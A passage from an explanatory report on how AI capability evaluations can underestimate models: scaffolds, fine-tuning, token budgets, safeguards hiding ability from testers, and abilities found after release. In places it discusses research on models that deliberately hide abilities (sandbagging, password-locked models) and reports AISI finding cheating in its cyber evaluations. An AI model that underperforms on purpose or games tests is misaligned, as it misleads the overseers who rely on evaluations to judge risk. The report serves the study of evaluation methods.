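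Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct on these tasks with all three Anthropic models, but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. With Sonnet and Opus, planner-then-executor, which has no reviewer, also beat ReAct once Starace excluded the faulty runs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from planning rather than from copies checking each other. Copies of the same model also share its gaps in knowledge, so a reviewer is likely to miss errors that those gaps caused the worker to make.

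No scaffold was best for every model. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest accuracy on Starace's harder tasks and was also the cheapest combination. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with plain ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a scaffold in which several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. Testing every model with the same scaffold can therefore underestimate one model much more than another.

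### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the tester doesn't have to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. The tester can train the model on demonstrations or reward it for good answers through reinforcement learning. METR (2024) measured how much such training could matter by comparing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web.

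With METR's basic scaffold, the original GPT-4, which was trained only to predict text, succeeded at about 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded at about 30%. METR gives the increase as 26 points, presumably calculated before rounding. The further training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's most elaborate agent.

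METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It rewrote prompts, added tools and used 8,947 human ratings to train a model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so careless elicitation could easily have lowered the success rate by as much as METR's extra work raised it.

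METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. The 26-point gain may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the original GPT-4. The 8-point gain may be too low for dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had less reason to train for them. METR could also fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service, which may have limited the gain. METR expected substantial room for improvement.

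Such experiments can't show how much ability the testers missed, because nobody knows the model's true maximum. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests the methods on models whose hidden abilities the researchers already knew. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities, but activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models that were hardest to elicit. Combining methods appeared to improve the results, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

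An earlier experiment of this type, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden ability. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked, though less reliably. Both studies may make elicitation look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities deliberately hidden in this way may be easier to recover than those a model fails to show for other reasons.

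### Teaching or revealing

When a model succeeds at a task after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the skill rather than revealed one it already had. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges this possibility. It suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably be trained to behave harmfully whenever a particular date appeared in its prompt.

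The content of the training examples helps to show whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill or brought out one it already had. In the experiment with password-locked models, training on demonstrations from a restricted subject also recovered performance outside that subject, which the model can't have learned from those demonstrations. Comparing two models provides another check. Suppose 50 solved exercises raise a model's score from 20% to 65% on exercises of a different type, but raise a smaller model's score only from 20% to 24%. The first model's gain must depend partly on something it had already learned. If both models reached 65%, teaching would be the better explanation.

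Testers can reduce the risk that training teaches the model new abilities by using training tasks that differ from those in the test. But the more the tasks differ, the more likely training is to miss whatever holds the model back on the test. Redwood Research describes this trade-off without offering a general solution.

If users can fine-tune a model themselves, it matters little for judging risk whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or brought out one it already had. Fine-tuning is cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, of which 0.01% is $5,000. The difference matters more when users can only write prompts. One of them may find a prompt that brings out an ability the model already had, but they probably won't find one for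 an ability that fine-tuning taught it. In that case, the fine-tuned score overstates what they can do.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Test scores give lower bounds on a model's capabilities, but to conclude that the model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, a level it won't exceed in use. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes what must be true for elicitation to provide one.

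The argument requires testers who are at least as good at elicitation as the users they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model, but not more capable than the whole machine-learning research community. The bound also lasts only as long as methods stay the same. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests when better scaffolds appear and restrict access if the results are worrying, but it can't restrict access once it has published the parameters.

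A model might also do better in real use than in tests without anyone making a special effort, because something about the test holds it back. Fine-tuning can rule this out only if the same obstacle is present during training. Redwood Research imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the problem.

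The training must also reward the best work the model can do, so people must be able to demonstrate such work or at least recognise it. That becomes difficult when the model's best strategy differs from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts could make it perform worse.

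Even with a good training signal, training may fail because the developer can't afford enough demonstrations. Some abilities may also be impossible to train for. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns over a month of continuous work by extending what it picked up on shorter tasks. A developer may have no practical way to train it on month-long tasks, and so no way to correct poor performance on them.

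These failures don't require a model to underperform on purpose, though much of Redwood Research's analysis deals with models that do. The developer must also extrapolate from the test tasks to real harm. An upper bound on what a model can do is most credible when the model is fixed, the likely attackers are few and less skilled than the testers, and the dangerous task closely resembles the tests. It is hardest to defend for a model with open weights, since anyone can improve the model later.

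### Safeguards that hide ability from outside testers

Independent testers often have to use the same product as the public, whose safeguards can keep them from testing everything the model can do. This happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Automated classifiers screened requests to Fable 5. When they detected a sensitive topic such as cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

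Another safeguard applied, without notice, to requests for help developing advanced language models. Anthropic feared that such help would speed up competitors with weaker protections. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original description. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering its activations or applying light fine-tuning. Anthropic would thus use elicitation methods to lower performance. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

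If Fable 5 then wrote poor code for training a model, a tester couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had suppressed it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this problem for researchers who rely on the model, and adds that users can't report a mistaken block they don't know about. It also gives the best argument for secrecy, which is that attackers can learn from visible blocks which attempts have failed and use that to search for a way around the safeguard.

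Anthropic reversed the policy by June 11. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told WIRED in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which had allowed a quick release with few mistaken blocks. From then on, Opus 4.8 would visibly take over these requests as well. Anthropic warned that this would temporarily increase mistaken blocks, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

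A visible block shows testers that they haven't measured the model's ability on a question, but they still don't know what that ability is. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure, so neither figure measures Fable 5's ability on the full set. If the underlying runs were the same, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions, and the scores don't show how Fable 5 would have done on them.

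Testers could also overlook the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry, so anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks, sometimes partway through.

A low score on blocked topics accurately reflects what the model can do for someone who can't get past the safeguards, but greatly understates what it can do for an approved user of Mythos 5 or a thief who steals the parameters. Anthropic itself could test the model without safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after a temporary suspension under US export controls, Anthropic announced a new classifier that would block more harmless coding requests. It also promised expanded access to future models before release to selected government partners, but not to academic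 researchers or other outside testers.

Anthropic says the safeguards of a later version, Fable 5.1, block the same kinds of risky cybersecurity exchanges, with some exceptions. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that companies pledge not to make undisclosed changes to how a model behaves in use, and that outside verification should eventually replace these voluntary pledges.

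## How the computing allowance in a test limits the score

A tester with a good prompt, a good scaffold and a model without safeguards still has to decide when to stop a run. Most tests of agents have a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may process and produce on one task. Budgets can reach millions of tokens because an agent calls the model many times, and the context is counted again on each call. Fifty calls with 50,000 tokens of context each would use 2.5 million tokens.

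Suppose a model can do three tasks, using 500,000 tokens for the first, 2 million for the second and 20 million for the third. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it finishes the first two, runs out on the third and scores 67%. A model that could not do the third task with any budget would get the same score.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the tokens that agents need for a task with the time it takes a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of the institute's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, the researchers took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs should not account for the pattern. If h is the human time and T the number of tokens, then roughly

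T = a × h^b

where a is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget gives short tasks a full attempt and cuts off long ones. For example, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

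The relation is only approximate. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Token use rises more steeply under this rule than under the formula, since a 40-hour week is only 2,400 times as long as a minute, so the rule is a very rough guide. The minimum number of tokens needed can also fall as models improve. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of the institute's longest cyber tasks in every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens each. AISI estimates that each task would take an expert at least eight hours.

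*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used on 500 programming tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result. Only three of the 500 tasks would take a person more than four hours, so the range of task lengths was narrow, and the study measured how many tokens agents used rather than the minimum they needed to succeed.

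### Capability curves

Testers can report a curve that shows the score at every budget. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published such curves for their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the score is S₀ at budget B₀ and rises by g points per doubling, then

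S(B) = S₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

If a model succeeds on 40% of tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and gains 4 percentage points each time the budget doubles, raising the budget to 50 million tokens (4.32 doublings) would add about 17 points and bring the score to 57%. For anyone who can pay for 50 million tokens, the elicitation gap is therefore at least 17 points. Further gains quickly get expensive. Reaching 80% would take ten doublings of the original budget, or about 2.6 billion tokens per task, if the score kept rising at the same rate. That rate must eventually fall, because no score can exceed 100%.

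If a model's score is still rising with added computing when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do for users with larger computing budgets. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, accepts a score at a fixed budget as sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a fairly low budget.

Testers usually plot score against token budget using only long runs, by noting how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. A run with a budget of 50 million tokens then also gives the result for 2.5 million. METR warns that this works only if the model doesn't plan around its budget. A model that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might choose a quicker approach. The curve would then be too low at small budgets and overstate the benefit of large ones. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

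### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can use the whole computing allowance on one long attempt or divide it among several parallel attempts. If a task needs 3 million tokens, a single attempt with 10 million may succeed, but ten attempts with 1 million each will all fail. Parallel attempts help more when a task is short and the model's first idea largely decides the outcome, because each attempt starts afresh.

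A long attempt eventually fills the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. Scaffolds get around this limit by compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary that the model writes. The agent can then continue, but the summary may leave out details.

Long attempts may not achieve much more than repeated short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with a simple strategy of making independent attempts and keeping the best. On four open-ended benchmarks, the agents improved no faster than this strategy once they had compacted their context a few times. Expert human contestants in programming competitions improved faster as they spent more effort. An agent that only matches repeated attempts still gains from a larger budget, but it isn't building on its earlier work as the contestants did.

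Repeated attempts can raise a model's score more than testers expect. In the 2026 post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers expected scores on the RE-Bench research tasks to level off soon as they gave agents more attempts, but the scores kept rising. Scores within a single attempt typically leveled off over time, but an agent could see its score on most of these tasks, so a scaffold could run many short attempts and keep the best.

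### AISI's tests on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) is the widest comparison of computing budgets. It covers up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models, three successive versions each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. For the two cyber benchmarks, the researchers used results that AISI had already collected under similar conditions.

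All the models in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold. The researchers gave them 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. They let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but stopped it after three or more consecutive answers that meant the same thing. They told the model whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that its answer had been saved in the other. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

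The table compares the budgets that published tests typically use with the largest that McFadyen and colleagues allowed. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The last column shows the result when the largest budget goes to ten attempts instead of one, counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points | Success with one attempt, then with ten sharing the same budget |
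|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63%, 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42%, 61% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66%, 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67%, 70% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50%, 78% |

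The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gain also varied greatly between models.

The gains on software are small compared with the increase of about 25% that AISI's summary gives for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 and 10 million tokens, because the starting points differ. Published software tests already use between half a million and 16 million tokens, so a tester misses much of the increase near the bottom of that range and almost none near the top.

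Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three possible reasons: a newer model might solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently on tasks within its reach, or use fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed (The Last Ones was excluded because it is a single task) and were more consistent on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. A budget that was enough to measure an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one, even if the newer model uses fewer tokens on the old tasks.

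### Cyber tasks and the 14-hour horizon

Budgets matter more in AISI's cyber tests. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks, which each test a skill such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, went unsolved by every model until the budget rose above 10 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the 50 million limit. In AISI's separate test of seven models on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Unlike building a better scaffold, this took no particular technical skill, so almost any user with enough money could do it.

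Larger budgets also lengthen the estimated time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers calculate a horizon by fitting a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. AISI uses 80% for its cyber tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased its estimate for the most capable models of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also makes the trend in horizons look steeper.

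The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest narrow cyber task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Experts have done just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, so the other task lengths are estimates. In May 2026, AISI wrote that success rates without the 2.5 million limit were too high for it to calculate horizons. It keeps the low limit for some tests because it can't compare models on a test that nearly every new one passes. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the recorded successes less reliable.

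Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found this effect in a study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. The exact horizons depend heavily on the tasks, but both groups found that tests limited to 2 or 2.5 million tokens missed a large part of what recent models could do in cybersecurity.

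### When more tokens don't help

On HealthBench, every model's score stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running a program, and little where feedback is weak or absent. HealthBench scores rose when the researchers counted the best of several answers. But models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a patient might not know which to keep.

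The same difficulty affects other results from the main experiment, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is unrealistic here, because a user who already had the correct answers would have no reason to ask the questions. It is more realistic in computer security, where a model can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it.

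Even in security, a test can make feedback unrealistically easy to get. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and that its performance was still improving at that limit. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real company, an early mistake could end the attack long before the tokens ran out.

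A model that runs out of tokens on a task might not have solved it with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security exercises. But nearly all the successes in these tests came within 2.5 million tokens, so a budget of 5 million would have added almost nothing. The model seems to have used its tokens on approaches that weren't working.

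The effect of a spending limit also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses the same completed runs to calculate what a model would have scored with less money. Spending more than $0.80 per task raised Claude Opus 4.8's success on Cybench, which tests attack skills, from 55.6% to 74.4%, but raised its score on defensive tasks only from 91.3% to 93.9%. A tester with a low spending limit would therefore have underestimated its ability to attack much more than its ability to defend, partly because the defensive score had little room left to rise.

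Agents also sometimes stop before using their whole budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which agents could check their remaining budget at any time but left more than half of their allowance for model use unused. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Testers sometimes have to tell an agent to keep going, as they did with GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train other models. Without that prompt, the score can be too low even when the budget is generous.

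Finally, an ability may be too expensive to matter. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. If one in ten succeeds, each success costs about $100, which is little compared with the cost of days of expert work. AISI and Irregular track this cost per success at different budgets. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed often, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when testers are mostly paying to prolong failed attempts. Many users could not afford a billion-token attempt, but they may soon be able to. METR cites research showing that a given level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, even as the best available performance requires more spending.

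### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers argued over whether limits on output had made reasoning models look incapable of solving puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, had tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

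The models had to write out every move without tools. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which was around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, many models failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy fell, the models also began to reason less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

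Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were flawed. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks but 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would have taken about 328,000. He ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely.

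The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and proposed that models stopped early without being cut off. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the first mistake typically came at around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks. Cutting an answer short would not explain mistakes that early.

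However, the models may have known the method despite their early mistakes. A model that gets each move wrong 2% of the time will make its first mistake after about 50 moves on average, and will complete all 255 moves without a mistake less than 1% of the time. Sinha and colleagues' running totals show how small error rates matter in long tasks. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

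Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removed the need for a long answer, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, limited to solvable cases, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, and the failures with three pairs in Apple's tests did not extend to every reasoning model of the time.

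The criticism did not invalidate the failures at around eight disks, which are good evidence that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of moves without tools. They are much weaker evidence of what someone using those models could accomplish, since a person with a computer could run Lawsen's program and get the whole solution. Shojaee and colleagues object that the models had probably seen such programs in training, and that allowing tools would reveal nothing about how the models reason. That is a fair reason to forbid tools in a study of reasoning, but a tester who wants to know what a user could do with the model has to allow them.

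## Abilities discovered after release

If tests miss some of a model's abilities, people should sometimes discover them once the model is in public use. According to *The Elicitation Game*, this has happened in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. The best-known cases vary in how good their evidence is, though. A higher score points to a late discovery only if it comes from the same parameters, or weights, as the earlier low score, because a newer model may simply be better.

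| Ability and model | Model available | Ability shown | Same weights? | What changed | Had the developer tested for it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems, text-davinci-002 | By April 2022 | May 2022 | Yes | One sentence in the prompt | Not known | Developers trained later models to reason step by step |
| Exercises on software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | June 2024 | Yes | Room to reason, tools, repeated attempts | Not known, but Meta had, and reported low scores | Calls for better testing |
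| High-school security exercises, GPT-4o | August 2024 | December 2024 | Partly | A better scaffold, repeated attempts | Yes, for security skills in general | Calls for harder exercises |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 18, 2023 | Within days | No | A new model, and prompts in chess notation | Not known | Corrections to claims that GPT models couldn't play |
| Locating photos, o3 | April 16, 2025 | The same month | Yes | People asked | In an earlier model, but reportedly not in o3 | Publicity and a privacy study |
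| Recognising flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, small and cheap models | Mostly 2025 | April 2026 | Yes | Testers showed the models where to look | Not known | A dispute over whether the comparison was fair |

### One sentence and 61 points

In early 2022, even the largest language models did badly on word problems that take several steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of such problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The model gave one answer per question and always chose the most likely next token, so repeated attempts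 can't explain the gain. Google's PaLM also improved, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith.

Other researchers had found that worked examples with written-out reasoning helped. They assumed that models needed examples for such problems and didn't report results without them. Kojima and colleagues found that the reasoning mattered more than the examples. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 33.8% when given eight solved examples without reasoning and 93.0% when given eight with reasoning.

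Some of the study's accuracy gains did not come from hidden ability. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the new prompt seemed to lift accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% probably means the model often failed to give a yes or no that the scoring program could read. When the researchers asked for the final answer in different words, the model scored 54.3% without step-by-step reasoning and 52.3% with it. The gain on MultiArith remained after the same change.

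Kojima and colleagues discovered this ability in a model whose weights had not changed since release, but they did so fairly soon after release. The model's training data ran to June 2021, and they tested it in April and May 2022, so it had been on sale for less than a year.

### Security tests that left out known methods

As late as 2024, some testers still weren't letting models reason before answering. That April, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models weren't yet likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. On one group of exercises, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test unrealistically hard because the model had to answer without reasoning first. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model reason, use tools and correct itself over up to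 16 steps. A program checked the results, so the model could also make several fresh attempts and keep one that worked.

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 1.00, which is the source of the claim that Naptime improved performance twentyfold. That figure compares one attempt under the old method with ten or more under the new one. Fortunately, Glazunov and Brand also reran the original prompt, both once and repeatedly, on the same models:

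| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With one attempt each, GPT-4 Turbo gained 69 points out of 100 from the scaffold. Ratios describe such gains poorly because they depend heavily on a starting score near zero. The improvement would be fiftyfold if measured from the 0.02 that Glazunov and Brand got when they repeated the original test.

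The weakest models gained little, partly because they had trouble operating the scaffold and partly because the prompt lacked an instruction to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72, so its first Naptime score was also an underestimate.

Results on a second group of exercises were less dramatic. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but some exercises had an easy, unintended solution. With those solutions removed, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.32 for 20 attempts at the original prompt under the same scoring. With a single attempt, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by only 0.06 and slightly lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

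Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that the models were dangerous. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before having a meaningful effect on a security researcher's daily work. Each exercise contained a flaw that the model could reach in a known way, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level security exercises, has a similar history. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 exercises it attempted, or 29%. GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100, and an elaborate agent called EnIGMA had solved 72. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) later solved 81 of 85 exercises, or 95%, with a simple ReAct agent that made a plan partway through and had five attempts at each exercise.

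The rise from 29% to 95% compares different models, so it can't by itself show how much ability the earlier testers missed, but Turtayev and colleagues' other results can. With the original agent design and one attempt per exercise, GPT-4 solved 40 exercises, the same number as before, and the newer GPT-4o solved only 26. GPT-4o solved 43 when given ten attempts, and 79 with the new design and five attempts. The 95% result also used a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning, but this added only two exercises. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, and GPT-4o had much more security skill than the old design could bring out. Turtayev and colleagues note that their results contradict OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, which suggested that the model's security skills were poor.

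The 95% score excludes 15 exercises that Turtayev and colleagues dropped, mostly because these relied on internet resources that were no longer available. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 81%, still above EnIGMA's 72%. The researchers also spent several weeks improving the agent by reading its logs on the same exercises, and they had no separate set to test the final design on, so part of the gain may not carry over to new exercises.

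Memorization may also have helped. While working on one exercise, the agent used a web address that appeared only in another and found that other exercise's answer, which suggests that the training data included parts of the benchmark. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those exercises were so simple that it needed only a turn or two. The researchers couldn't determine the extent of the contamination, but they believed that the improvement was genuine.

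In both security cases, the testers who reported low scores had left out methods that other researchers had already published. The way they tested delayed the discoveries, which a competent team could have made on the day of release.

### Chess and the wrong model

In 2023, many people believed that GPT models couldn't play chess, and videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves were popular. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that the poor play was partly due to the prompts, and that with the right prompt ChatGPT could play at a rating of about 1000, the level of a weak club player.

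OpenAI then released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on September 18. Within days, people online found that it could play chess well. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to a chess website, gave it the moves so far in standard notation, and asked it to continue the text. The model beat him, and in at least a few thousand moves it made no illegal ones. GPT-4, released earlier, couldn't get through a game against him without making several illegal moves. A later note on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* puts the new model's rating at 1800 to 2000.

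This ability was discovered within days, in a model with new weights, although people often cite it as a hidden ability. The case does show that a result for one model can badly mislead people about another. Chat models' failures had looked like a limit on what language models could do, but a model from the same company that was not its most advanced did not have that limit.

Carlini also found that the model's success on a chess puzzle depended on the moves leading up to it. He gave the model several thousand puzzles, each with either the moves from the real game or a legal but absurd sequence that ended in the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences. Carlini gives two possible explanations. One is context matching, and the other is that the strange moves may have made the model lose track of the pieces. A tester who used only absurd sequences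 to set up the positions would have underestimated the model's success rate by half.

### A question nobody had asked

On April 16, OpenAI (2025) released o3, a reasoning model that could crop and transform images and search the web while it reasoned. Later that month, the journalist Kelsey Piper showed it a photo of an ordinary-looking beach, and it correctly named the beach, which is in Monterey, California. She had written a very long prompt for this task, adding advice whenever the model made a mistake.

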